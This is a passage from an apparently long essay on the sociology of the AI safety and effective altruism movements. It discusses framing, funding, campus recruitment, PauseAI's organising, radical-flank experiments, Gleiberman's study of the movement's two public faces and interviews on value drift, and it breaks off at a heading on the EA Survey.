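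In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* magazine that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects the death of "every single member of the human species and all biological life on Earth". His diagnosis is grave, but he identifies the culprit only as "somebody". Unlike tenants with a grievance against their landlord, his readers don't learn from this sentence whom to be angry with. They can easily infer the remedy, that nobody should build such a system. Elsewhere in the article Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, which only governments could impose.

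The motivational part is the weakest. Benford and Snow list four kinds of reason that organisers give people for acting: the problem is severe, it is urgent, action can work, and acting is right. Yudkowsky's warning presents a problem that could hardly be more severe or urgent, but it gives ordinary readers nothing practical to do, and someone who believes it might reasonably despair.

The article did move some people. John Sherman, a television producer in Baltimore, became a campaigner after reading it, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), whose title uses internet slang for ordinary people. Sherman now thinks persuading the public "that they can make a difference" matters more than persuading them that superintelligence is bad. In the same Transformer piece, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First names the missing culprit as "an unaccountable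 set of billionaire investors and executives". This gives people someone to be angry with and connects AI to layoffs and surveillance. It also changes the diagnosis. If the problem is that the wrong people control AI, an accountable government could safely build the same system, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it would kill everybody no matter who built it.

Polletta and Chen (2011), reviewing research on culture in movements, report that clear, focused and coherent frames are more likely to win people over. Some of the evidence comes from Cress and Snow's study of fifteen organisations that campaigned for homeless people. The groups with an articulate diagnosis and remedy were the most likely to get what they wanted. Asking service providers to fix the conditions in shelters counts as articulate, unlike blaming "the government" for "homelessness". By this standard, a demand to halt large training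 runs would also be articulate, but a call for "responsible AI" would not. However, fifteen groups is a small sample, and a well-run group may be better both at stating its demands and at winning them. Experiments in which randomly chosen readers see different warnings are a better guide to wording.

### Donors, beneficiaries and student clubs

Resource mobilisation theory explains the rise of social movements by looking at who has money, free time and an organisation. McCarthy and Zald set it out in 1977 in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, in response to the many early theories of protest that assumed movements form when enough people are angry. They argued that almost every society contains enough discontent to supply a movement at any time, so discontent can't explain why one appears when it does.

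McCarthy and Zald also distinguished between people who would gain directly from a movement's success and "conscience" supporters, who give money or time without standing to gain. White northerners who sent cheques to the civil rights movement were conscience supporters. Most effective altruists are too, since a programmer in Boston who donates bednets to Malawi doesn't benefit from them. AI safety is harder to classify because, if the danger is real, everyone alive would benefit from averting it, including the donors. But few people think of themselves as beneficiaries, and future generations can't donate, so the field has depended heavily on a few very rich donors.

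According to AcaWiki's *Resource mobilization and social movements*, McCarthy and Zald predicted that an organisation funded by isolated supporters, who have little contact with each other, would recruit beneficiaries for strategic purposes rather than for organisational work. An AI safety group of this kind might fly a laid-off illustrator to a hearing to testify and leave the planning to its staff. McCarthy and Zald offered eleven hypotheses in all, and the notes on the reading list for University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Soc 924* describe some as "clearly wrong" and others as "quite useful".

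Theorists also differ over where a movement's resources come from. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, one version of the theory stresses outside sponsors who provide money, organisation and strategy, while the other stresses what ordinary members can supply themselves, as they did through Black churches in the civil rights movement.

University AI safety clubs are an almost pure case of sponsorship. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made AI risk a priority in 2016, when the subject offered little money or status. It set out to train young people who would join the leading companies and press for change from inside. In July 2023 the Anchorage Daily News reported that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses in a year and a half, many of them led by students on Open Philanthropy's fellowship. The fellowship paid undergraduate leaders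 up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance, and covered up to $100,000 of their group's annual costs. McCarthy and Zald had traced the growth of activism in the 1960s to students with time to spare, whereas this fellowship is large enough to pay students for their time.

Gabriel Mukobi, who helped start Stanford's club in 2022, announced it with a drawing of a tree in which the soil was a broad group of students, the roots were the most promising ones, and the trunk was the pipeline that would carry them up. To protect the group's reputation, Mukobi planned to "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". The club offered free bubble tea at its introductory session and ran seminars for course credit. By mid-2023, about 100 students had completed its discussion programmes. Such clubs taught machine learning and helped members find jobs at AI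 start-ups and safety organisations.

An organiser who wanted a mass movement would welcome anyone, including a sceptical professor who signed petitions. The clubs looked for a few people who could do technical work, which makes sense if research is the bottleneck, because recruiting more marchers wouldn't get it done. But a student who hopes for a job at an AI company also has a good reason not to protest outside its offices.

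### Collective identity and everyday choices

Movements can pay organisers, but most protesters are unpaid and would share in the benefits of success even if they stayed at home. Francesca Polletta and James Jasper, in *Collective Identity and Social Movements* (2001), argued that many take part because they feel a bond with a wider group and see protesting as what people like them do. They define collective identity as a person's "cognitive, moral, and emotional connection" with such a group. Agreeing with everything the group believes is neither necessary nor sufficient for feeling this connection.

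Polletta and Jasper add that activists prefer tactics that suit their idea of themselves, even when other tactics might work better. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a separate organisation from PauseAI, has said its protests are small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". People who pride themselves on careful reasoning may find it hard to chant. One demand at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 was that company heads should commit to a pause if everyone else did too, which is a sensible position but makes a poor slogan. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly men and nearly all white, which is unlikely to have helped other passers-by feel that the protest was for people like them.

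*Lifestyle Movements* (2012), by Ross Haenfler, Brett Johnson and Ellis Jones, describes movements whose members try to change society mainly through their own everyday choices, work at becoming a certain kind of person, and need little formal organisation. One example is voluntary simplicity, whose followers deliberately work and buy less. Effective altruism partly fits this description. Its members pledge a tenth of their income, often give up meat and choose jobs by how much good they do, but the movement also has formal organisation, including conferences, foundations and salaried staff.

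Personal choices work for charity because each one does some good by itself. A donor's bednets protect children whether or not anyone else gives. People can't reduce the risk of extinction from AI by shopping differently, because the outcome depends on a few companies and governments. The closest equivalent to a lifestyle choice is a career, so a movement used to asking what its members should do with their working lives will tend to produce researchers and policy analysts. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because effective altruists who work on animal welfare have paid for pressure campaigns against companies that keep hens in cages.

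### Freedom Summer

The best-known evidence on why people join risky campaigns comes from the summer of 1964, when civil rights organisations invited college students to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. Volunteers risked arrest, beatings and death. In June, members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers, including Andrew Goodman, a student who had just arrived.

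Doug McAdam found the original application forms and compared 720 people who went with 241 who withdrew. The applicants had filled in the forms beforehand, so they couldn't adjust their stated motives to fit what they later did. The two groups differed little in conviction. Milan's *Activism and social linkages* reproduces a passage from McAdam's book that describes the volunteers as "not appreciably more committed" than the no-shows. But the volunteers belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other people who were going. McAdam could identify these ties because the forms asked applicants to name people who should hear about their summer, and he could check whether those people had applied too.

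A student whose roommate is also getting on the bus may find it easier to be brave than one who knows nobody there. Quietly giving in to worried parents may also be harder, because the student would have to explain staying behind.

All 961 people in the study had cared enough about civil rights to apply. Without indifferent people for comparison, the study doesn't show that attitudes are unimportant. Ties helped determine which applicants went, but friends may also resemble each other in ways that the application forms didn't record, such as courage or having enough money to skip a summer job. In later work with Ronnelle Paulsen, McAdam found that ties can encourage or discourage participation, and that they draw people in when joining fits an identity they already value.

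Going to Mississippi also seems to have made people more politically active. Decades later, participants were more active than the accepted applicants who had stayed at home, according to Hamilton College's *doug mcadam speaks on the civic effects of teach for america*. McAdam thought that the volunteers who stayed active did so partly because they kept up their ties to organisations and other activists. He doubted that youth service generally has this effect on later activism, and he did not find it in Teach For America, which places graduates, many of them from selective colleges, in schools in poor areas. A prestigious fellowship may therefore launch many careers in AI safety without producing lifelong activists.

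A nurse in Ohio who tells a pollster that AI frightens her is further from joining a movement than McAdam's no-shows were, because she has never applied for anything and probably knows nobody who goes to meetings about AI. The Stanford students knew each other, and some of them joined the group before they believed that AI was dangerous. Mukobi cared mainly about animal welfare and at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. He then joined the university's effective altruism club, and by 2022 he was founding an AI safety group. Rapid progress in AI also helped to persuade him.

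### Why a small network seemed enough

AI safety also stayed small because some of its leaders wanted it to. They feared that publicity would make governments and companies race to build AI. This fear had some basis. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* warned the public about AI and, according to Transformer, was part of the reason OpenAI's founders started the company.

Small groups could also get results. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes AI researchers as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share standards of knowledge and a policy aim. Officials listen to such people when a subject is new and technical. AI researchers were also scarce, so their employers did not want to lose them. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon, and Google announced that it would not renew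 the contract. That year, 50 researchers said they would boycott a South Korean university over its links to an arms company, and the university soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons. Many of these activists were worried about war or discrimination and had no particular view on extinction, but people in AI safety could see from the boycott that 50 well-placed researchers could get results without a mass movement.

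Belfield warned that the opportunity might shrink as AI became more political. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had pleased many safety advocates. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a group of political funds, launched with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry. Experts who had relied on private access now faced opponents who could offer politicians votes and money.

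### The dispute over mass organising

Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, made the case for a broad AI safety movement in June 2025. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* set out the group's list of five ingredients for a movement: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. It found AI safety short of nearly all of them. People's complaints about AI were scattered, most users enjoyed their chatbots, and no disaster had made the risks feel immediate. The list combines framing theory with both versions of resource mobilisation. It has the same weakness as Kanter's list of commitment mechanisms, because anyone who looks back at a successful movement can find all five ingredients.

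In a mid-2026 appeal to donors, PauseAI argues that many politicians already accept its case but have nothing to gain by acting on it. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told the group's Brussels conference that she agreed with it but needed more public support. PauseAI concludes that another expert briefing won't help, but that letters from a few thousand voters would, even if they were clumsy, because politicians look at how many letters they get and not at how well they are written.

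PauseAI openly relies on McAdam for recruitment. Its organisers train volunteers to bring in people who already trust them, and to train further organisers. It relies on resource mobilisation for everything else. By its own account, it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and has groups in more than 15 countries, and its French chapter has over 100 paying members. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. This forecast is bold, given that PauseAI's biggest march drew 300 people, some of whom came because of present-day harms rather than extinction.

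Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that such a movement would probably do harm even if it grew. In Leicht's view, a movement must frame its cause as a simple demand that stays the same for years, but good AI policy keeps changing with the technology. Campaigners who had organised around a halt at the level of GPT-4, or around strict rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, would already be defending outdated demands, and supporters tend to treat a new demand as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but AI safety campaigners have no similar way to show that the risk of extinction has fallen. Leicht therefore expects the movement to drift towards popular complaints about jobs, the environment and big technology companies.

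Leicht's other main worry is that if rich donors pay to build a movement, opponents can dismiss even genuine public concern as "astroturf", or fake grass roots. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to drop a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and he believes that opposition to the ban carried weight because it looked spontaneous. He in effect accepts resource mobilisation theory's account of how movements grow and treats it as a reason not to pay for one. He would rather have what McCarthy and Zald call beneficiaries speak for themselves, in separate groups with narrow interests, such as artists, workers or parents. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned for laws against sexual images of children.

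PauseAI tries to prevent drift by having its chapters adopt a common charter, and the central organisation can take away their right to use the name. But a charter can only keep the demand fixed, and Leicht complains that a fixed demand goes out of date. PauseAI partly concedes this when it describes the pause as a means it would give up for a better one, though it insists that a movement can't rally behind a hedged list of policies. Its best reply is that a demand for a pause will go out of date more slowly than a threshold stated as a number of operations.

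The campaigners Transformer interviewed in 2026 would go further than PauseAI and welcome the popular complaints. McCoy argues that Congress will pass laws on AI in any case, and that whoever has organised voters will shape them. Extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in one 2025 poll, so the cause has little to lose by joining people who worry about jobs, children or data centres. Sociologists call this frame bridging, the linking of complaints that fit together but have separate followings. Leicht's warning about drift applies most strongly to such an alliance. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm it, citing the quarrel over how much water data centres use.

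McAdam's findings support PauseAI's way of recruiting people for difficult work, but they don't show that those recruits will change any votes. Leicht's claim about astroturf rests mostly on one Senate vote, and nobody knows how it would have gone if the senators had learned of a paid campaign. Advocates of a coalition have the simplest argument, since a cause that draws a few hundred marchers needs allies, but they can't promise that those allies will still care about extinction when legislators are considering a bill.

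### Radical flanks

Leicht also fears that protesters will discredit the experts. Movements usually have a radical flank, a part with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest. This flank might make moderates look reasonable by contrast, or make the whole movement look unreasonable. Past movements are poor evidence for either effect, because groups sometimes turn radical as a result of the moderates' success or failure.

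Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about one group in a movement, then read about a second, moderate group in the same movement and rated it. The experimenters varied the first group's demands and tactics separately, but gave everyone the same description of the moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions for farm animals or a complete end to the use of animals. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, doused delivery trucks in blood and sometimes advocated violence. In the climate experiment, the first group's radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

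| Average rating of the moderate group | Animal rights, other group peaceful | Animal rights, other group radical | Climate, other group peaceful | Climate, other group radical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification with it | 4.09 | 4.44 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Support for it | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it | Not measured | Not measured | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| How radical its tactics seemed | 2.28 | 2.15 | 19.1 | 14.9 |

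The columns show the effect of the first group's tactics. The climate experiment used a longer rating scale. In both experiments, radical tactics by one group slightly raised support for the moderate group, by about a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary). Support for the radical group itself fell, from 3.94 to 2.99 in the animal rights experiment. Radical demands had almost no effect on how people saw the moderates. Support for the wider cause did not fall.

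That last result seems to clash with six earlier experiments by Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff, summarised by Stanford Graduate School of Business, in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. But those experiments tested how protesters affect their own cause, while Simpson and colleagues added a moderate group for people to prefer. Later results are mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports experiments in which people read made-up newspaper articles about protests. In a British experiment with 485 people, a radical flank raised support for the moderates, but in an American one with 455 it only lowered support for the radicals. There is also some evidence from a real protest. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022, and those who became more aware of the group also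 tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

PauseAI has a radical demand but uses peaceful, legal tactics. If the experimental findings apply to it, it should neither help nor hurt the policy organisations much. A group that broke the law might help them a little, if the public could tell it apart from them. Simpson and colleagues gave their groups different names and separate descriptions, and had participants read about one right after the other, which they admit makes a contrast more likely. They also expect the benefit to shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the radicals and the moderates are one group.

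Leicht thinks this would happen in AI safety, where protesters and policy organisations may share donors and few outsiders can tell the groups apart. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a group that blocks data centre entrances and a policy institute that briefs legislators, and telling half of the readers that the same foundation funds both.

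## Fieldwork and studies of the movements' own texts

The theories of commitment and protest come mostly from studies of churches, communes and older political movements. Several researchers have since studied effective altruism and AI safety directly, by interviewing members or reading what members write to each other. Researchers can learn a lot from reading, because effective altruists argue about their own movement in public and leave the arguments online for years.

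### Two versions of effective altruism

*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) is based on four years of following these arguments without joining in. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student in Antwerp, collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them. They included 849 items from the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and 242 from LessWrong, along with tax forms, podcasts and course syllabi. Gleiberman chose not to interview members because the Centre for Effective Altruism coaches people on how to talk to journalists and researchers, and forum posts seemed likely to be more candid.

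Gleiberman argues that the movement has had two versions from the start. Newspapers and newcomers get the public one, which is about helping the world's poorest people through charities with good evidence behind them. Leaders and highly committed members care more about existential risk, especially from AI, and about transhumanist hopes such as settling other planets and uploading minds to computers. Both groups use the same vocabulary:

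| Phrase | What newcomers take it to mean | What core members mean, according to Gleiberman |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People count equally wherever they live | People count equally whenever they live, including the far future |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials | Calculations that multiply benefits by estimated probabilities |
| Openness to unusual ideas | Deworming pills may help schoolchildren more than books | AI may matter more than malaria |
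| Effective giving | Bednets, or cash for poor families | Training and supporting people who work on AI risk |

Gleiberman thinks the trust that effective altruists earn with the first meaning carries over to the second. A newcomer who has accepted that a child in Malawi counts as much as a child next door finds it easier to accept that a child born in a thousand years counts too.

The usual history is that effective altruists started with poverty and discovered AI later, which fits many members but not some of the founders. Toby Ord had the idea for Giving What We Can in 2007, while a researcher at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Bostrom helped create the new organisation's first logo. Nick Beckstead co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010 and talked to the press about poverty. By 2011 his doctoral work was about existential risk.

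In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach as a funnel, an image borrowed from marketing. At the top, a large audience hears about the movement. Some of them become followers, who read about it, and then participants, who may let its research guide their donations. Contributors volunteer or run local groups. The narrow end consists of a small core, who build their careers around the movement, and its leaders. The Centre calls the loss of people along the way "leakage". Its tiers for 2025 narrow in much the same way, from 58,000 people "exploring" to about 2,700 in jobs it rates as high-impact.

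Many groups, including churches and chess clubs, could describe their recruitment as a funnel, but Gleiberman objects to this one because the cause changes as people become more involved. People who joined to fight malaria end up working on AI, a process the study calls indoctrination. But the same result could occur without anyone changing their mind, if people who care most about poverty leave sooner than people who care most about AI. Gleiberman notes that many who resisted the new emphasis on AI seem to have drifted away since 2018. Forum posts can't show how much of the change came from persuasion and how much from departures, because people who leave mostly stop posting.

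### Whether the ambiguity was deliberate

Some people in these movements argued for playing down existential risk in public. In 2011, on a utilitarian forum called Felicifia, a high-school student remarked that the careers group that became 80,000 Hours always talked about saving lives and never mentioned other things to donate to. A pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can replied that this was exactly right, and that the group should talk about lives saved in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). The group could direct money there later, the leader added, if a good opportunity came up. In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that existential risk "cannot be the public face of EA". The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, agreed that people like him should keep fairly quiet about them in public.

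A defender can answer that everybody teaches the easy material first. Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that listeners can only follow an argument that starts from something they already accept, and that anyone who skips steps will sound crazy. The poverty case and the AI case both rest on counting strangers equally and comparing causes by how much good a donation does, and it is sensible to introduce those ideas with bednets.

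That defence doesn't cover everything Gleiberman found. A physics teacher who starts with falling apples also tells the class that relativity is on the syllabus. Yudkowsky's stated reason for keeping AI out of view was partly that it would be bad publicity, which is a reason not to mention it at all. Donors also have more to lose than students if they misunderstand what the person addressing them believes. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan complained that some introductory articles used poverty examples although Brennan knew their writers donated only to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. In 2018 Jonas Vollmer said his fundraising organisation prioritised the long-term future, but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

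The core material was also public. Gleiberman used no private channels and describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight". 80,000 Hours has put AI at or near the top of its list of problems since 2016, and Peter Singer included a chapter on extinction risks in his 2015 book on effective altruism. This is a good answer to anyone who alleges a conspiracy, but a weaker one to a donor who watched a TED talk, gave money for bednets and had no reason to look for a utilitarian forum.

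Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016 and now runs programmes that lead into AI safety, thought the case for focusing on the far future was sound but was uneasy that it appeared so little in introductory material. This reminded Kulveit, "with some exaggeration", of a conspiracy or a church. By contrast, a forum user called Jeremy, who came for the poverty charities and took several years to accept longtermism, "never felt duped or bait-and-switched". People who did feel duped had less reason to stay and write about it, so they are probably underrepresented on the forum.

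Gleiberman's choice of texts has the opposite effect. The study gave priority to posts by leaders and core members, and to posts about outreach and communication, where people will naturally seem preoccupied with publicity. A random sample of posts would better show how much of the movement's attention went to managing its image.

Gleiberman also suggests that many committed members support poverty charities mainly because it makes the movement look good. Some members say so themselves. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2021 that the main reason not to focus entirely on longtermism was that it would break implicit promises to outsiders. But Moore estimates that about half of the money from effective giving organisations still goes to global health, which seems far too much to spend mainly on the movement's image.

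Interviews suggest a more ordinary explanation, that the movement hasn't settled the argument. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) combines three earlier studies, on tropical disease, lab-grown meat and transhumanism. For the transhumanism study, Taillandier interviewed 46 people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism between 2016 and 2021, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London. The team later added 15 interviews on AI safety. One interviewee doesn't fit easily into either of Gleiberman's versions. This person knew the case for longtermism well, but distrusted large estimates of expected value as "kind of like magic numbers" and still gave mostly to a malaria charity.

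Another interviewee said people lose patience with evidence, because a randomised trial takes a lot of money and effort and may then find barely any difference between those who got the help and those who didn't. "People have gotten tired of that level of rigour," the interviewee said. If this is common, some people moved from bednets to AI because they were worn out by measuring the effects of charity, without anyone having to lead them there. Taillandier and colleagues conclude that effective altruists are torn between a philanthropy in which experts direct money towards steady, measurable progress and one in which donors bet on technological breakthroughs that could change everything. The researchers treat the quarrel over causes as a real dispute rather than evidence of inconsistency.

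Gleiberman has shown that between about 2011 and 2015 several influential people deliberately presented effective altruism to the public as a movement about poverty. The evidence for a movement-wide strategy is weaker, since other members objected on the forums these people used. By 2019 an official guide warned organisers that recruits who heard only about poverty could feel misled. Gleiberman accepts that everyone involved sincerely believes they are doing good.

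The ambiguity matters less now. In 2026, a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania profiled the campus effective altruism club and introduced its members as people determined to save humanity from AI. A student who attends after reading that has not been misled about the cause.

### How AI safety researchers build a field

Many people at the narrow end of the funnel now produce research, forecasts and policy advice. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied them in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is a group's habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed worked at the time, lists four activities as the study's "sites": online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

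Ahmed's team argues that these activities reinforce each other. Suppose forecasters publish an early date for human-level AI, and a student who reads it on a forum decides that the problem can't wait. A careers adviser suggests research, the student posts a paper on the same forum, and the next round of forecasters reads it. An essay prize on the subject brings in a few more students. Each step is reasonable, and together they increase the number of people who think the problem is urgent.

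According to the study, the culture fuses "moral convictions and knowledge claims". Somebody who has already decided that preventing extinction is the best use of a life may then earn a living estimating how likely extinction is. This gives them a motive to find the risk large, but it doesn't show that they overestimate it. Most cancer researchers think cancer is important, and people don't dismiss their results for that reason, largely because others repeat the experiments.

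*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examines ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Even that would be low for a field whose failures might be irreversible. Independent verification is one of eight principles Navaie proposes for the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own institutions outside the universities escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

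The introduction to the study by Ahmed's team drew only three comments when someone posted it on the rationalists' forum. One reader found it hard to read and couldn't identify the main point, the person who posted it explained that they hadn't written it, and the third comment was about formatting.

Ahmed's team also describes the overlapping groups in AI safety as one coherent community. The Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025) announces a talk by Ahmed with the stronger phrase "epistemic monoculture" in its title, along with early results from separate interviews with alignment researchers. Other interviews suggest that "monoculture" is too strong. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts in the field a standard list of questions, beginning with what the first human-level AI would look like,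 and found more disagreement than an outsider might expect. People can share forums, funders and habits of argument and still disagree about what will happen, so the experts' answers are stronger evidence against uniform conclusions than against a common culture.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 peer-reviewed AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Catastrophic risks hardly appeared, though many people give them as the reason the field exists. Only about 1% of the papers studied people.

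The researchers may still care about catastrophe, since someone can study a model's inner workings out of fear of extinction and see no reason to mention it to a conference reviewer. The count also leaves out forum posts, where Ahmed's team found that much of the community's life takes place. But the result suggests that the moral conviction and the technical claim are easier to separate in the published work than the word "fuses" implies. A reviewer can check whether a method for reading a model's internal states works without a view on whether AI will kill everybody.

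Ahmed is more worried about how the ideas spread outside the field. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimates that around a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She also says that philanthropists pay to place journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that some fellows arrive with the community's assumptions. Readers may then mistake a minority view for the consensus. Her concern about publicity is fair, though by her estimate about four-fifths of the people on *TIME*'s lists come from outside AI safety.

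### A recruit's path from pizza to a job

Together, the accounts in these studies form a rough path from first contact to a career. The path combines different people's experiences, and many recruits will have skipped a step or stopped halfway.

Involvement often begins at a dull meeting. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of Penn's revived club, with cheap pizzas, students chatting about their career plans and a president struggling with his slides. Apart from its subject, the meeting could have been any student society's. Someone who goes no further has learned a few ideas but has not taken on a new identity.

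The next step is usually reading. Ahmed's team opens its study with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* with the other members and starts following forum debates. The introductory courses that Gleiberman examined teach students to distrust their intuitions and take strange ideas seriously. This lesson in how to think can also become a source of group pride. One member wrote in 2021 that effective altruists and rationalists have an edge because "we follow arguments to their conclusions even when it's weird". The "we" is a good sign of collective identity. It separates members from outsiders by their willingness to follow an argument, which students can start to practise soon after joining a reading group.

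Meeting people has an influence that reading doesn't. Kulveit went to a conference in Oxford to learn what the movement's leading thinkers believed, and found that most of them cared about the far future. Another forum user described this influence more frankly in 2020. This person had come for evidence-based charity but noticed that "basically all the smart EA people I trust seem to be into longtermism", and felt a vague obligation to join in. The user also thought longtermism seemed well argued, but was plainly influenced by the people as well as the argument. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan, who worked on community-building at the Centre for Effective Altruism, recommended one-to-one conversations, partly because people seem to change their minds more readily in person. Collins's theory of interaction rituals would predict this.

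Career advice then turns a belief into a plan, and money can speed this up a great deal. Gleiberman describes a 17-year-old who, in about a year of involvement, had done work experience at Bostrom's institute, interned at another organisation in the movement, attended a summer programme, and won a university scholarship and a $50,000 fellowship. A further grant paid for them to leave school early, move to Oxford and study for exams in a building that housed several effective altruism organisations. Few recruits can have had a year like that, and Gleiberman chose the case to show how quickly this process could happen. By the end of it, though, the teenager's education, income and surroundings all came from the movement, which is the situation Coser had in mind when he wrote about greedy institutions.

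The imaginary student in Ahmed's study ends up at a technology company, building large language models by day and reading safety papers from the forums in the evening. The student's identity has long since formed by the time the student notices that the same community has influenced most of the important decisions of the past few years and is influencing what journalists and politicians think about AI. In interviews about loss of commitment, one organiser of a local group said of effective altruism that "it just defines me so much", and another person said that running activities aligned people with the movement more than attending them did.

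The studies suggest that identity starts to form in the reading group, gets stronger when recruits meet people they admire, and becomes hard to give up once they have a role. They don't show that the reading group caused any of this, because students who enjoy following weird arguments to their conclusions are more likely to sign up in the first place. Six of the eighteen people in the interviews on lost commitment said they had held these beliefs before they came across effective altruism. Interviewees could only guess what would have happened without the movement. One said, "I think that I would be doing it on a desert island," while another thought that growing up in a country with no effective altruists would probably have made it much harder to get so interested.

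### Being an effective altruist, and ceasing to be one

For an undergraduate dissertation in social anthropology, Wiaterek asked members of the effective altruism movement what "being an EA" means to them. The research ran from August 2022 to May 2023. FTX collapsed during that period, and some members were reconsidering whether they wanted to be called EAs. Wiaterek argues that effective altruism works as a lifestyle movement, and describes members' altruism as a form of sharing across distance and time.

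Anthropologists often distinguish sharing from giving a present. A present tends to create a debt, while a hunter who shares meat hands it to whoever is there and hungry and expects no thanks. On this reading, a donor who sends a tenth of a salary to strangers is treating them like people at the same camp. This picture is much warmer than the usual one of calculating philanthropists, and some donors may feel this way. Wiaterek worked with a few examples and doesn't claim that they represent the movement, so they can show that some effective altruists live like this but not how many.

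The interviews on lost commitment come from a thesis on "value drift", effective altruists' term for gradually losing the values that brought someone into the movement. The thesis opens with an invented example of a man who pledges half his income to a malaria charity and five years later drives a Ferrari. The interviewer talked to eighteen people, mostly for 30 to 60 minutes, and sorted their answers into themes. Ten of them had jobs in line with the movement's goals, and eleven had taken the Giving What We Can pledge.

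Fifteen of the eighteen said they had not become noticeably less committed. The other three had jobs outside the movement's main causes. One of them had moved away from a city with many effective altruists and found that, among other kinds of people, "different parts of me took over". After returning and hearing what everyone was working on, this person began to feel "I'm not doing anything good with my life" and came back to the movement. This is the most suggestive story in the thesis, because the same person's commitment fell and then rose as the people around them changed. But it is one person's recollection, and a change in mood might have caused both the move and the loss of interest.

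Most of the other interviewees also thought contact with the community mattered. Fifteen people named losing touch with it as a reason why they or others might leave. Twelve mentioned competing values, and ten brought up having children. Some had already accepted that their values competed. One person cared about animals but would still eat their mother's home-cooked turkey, because the meal meant a lot to her. Another, who would look as committed as ever from the outside, admitted that the work had come to have little to do with animals and a lot to do with social pressure and "wanting to show somebody something".

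The thesis can't show how many people drift, because the interviewer found sixteen of the eighteen interviewees through effective altruism Facebook groups, which include few people who have left. The interviewer also worked for an organisation that promotes effective altruism, and some interviewees hoped for a job in one, so they had a reason to sound loyal. Those who kept up with the community seemed to keep their values, but it isn't clear which came first, since people who are losing interest also stop going to meetings.

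Deciding who has drifted is difficult. One interviewee had noticed the movement's leaders turning towards AI but expected to keep working against malaria, perhaps moving from prevention to treatment. In a few years, other effective altruists might think this person had drifted, but the interviewee saw it as "a change in the community's values that I don't progress to".

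## Surveys of members

The interviewee who expected to go on fighting malaria while the movement turned to AI may be one of a handful of such people or one of thousands. A survey can show which, at least among those who answer it, in a way that interviews can't. Effective altruists have been filling in surveys about themselves since 2014.

### Who answers the EA Survey

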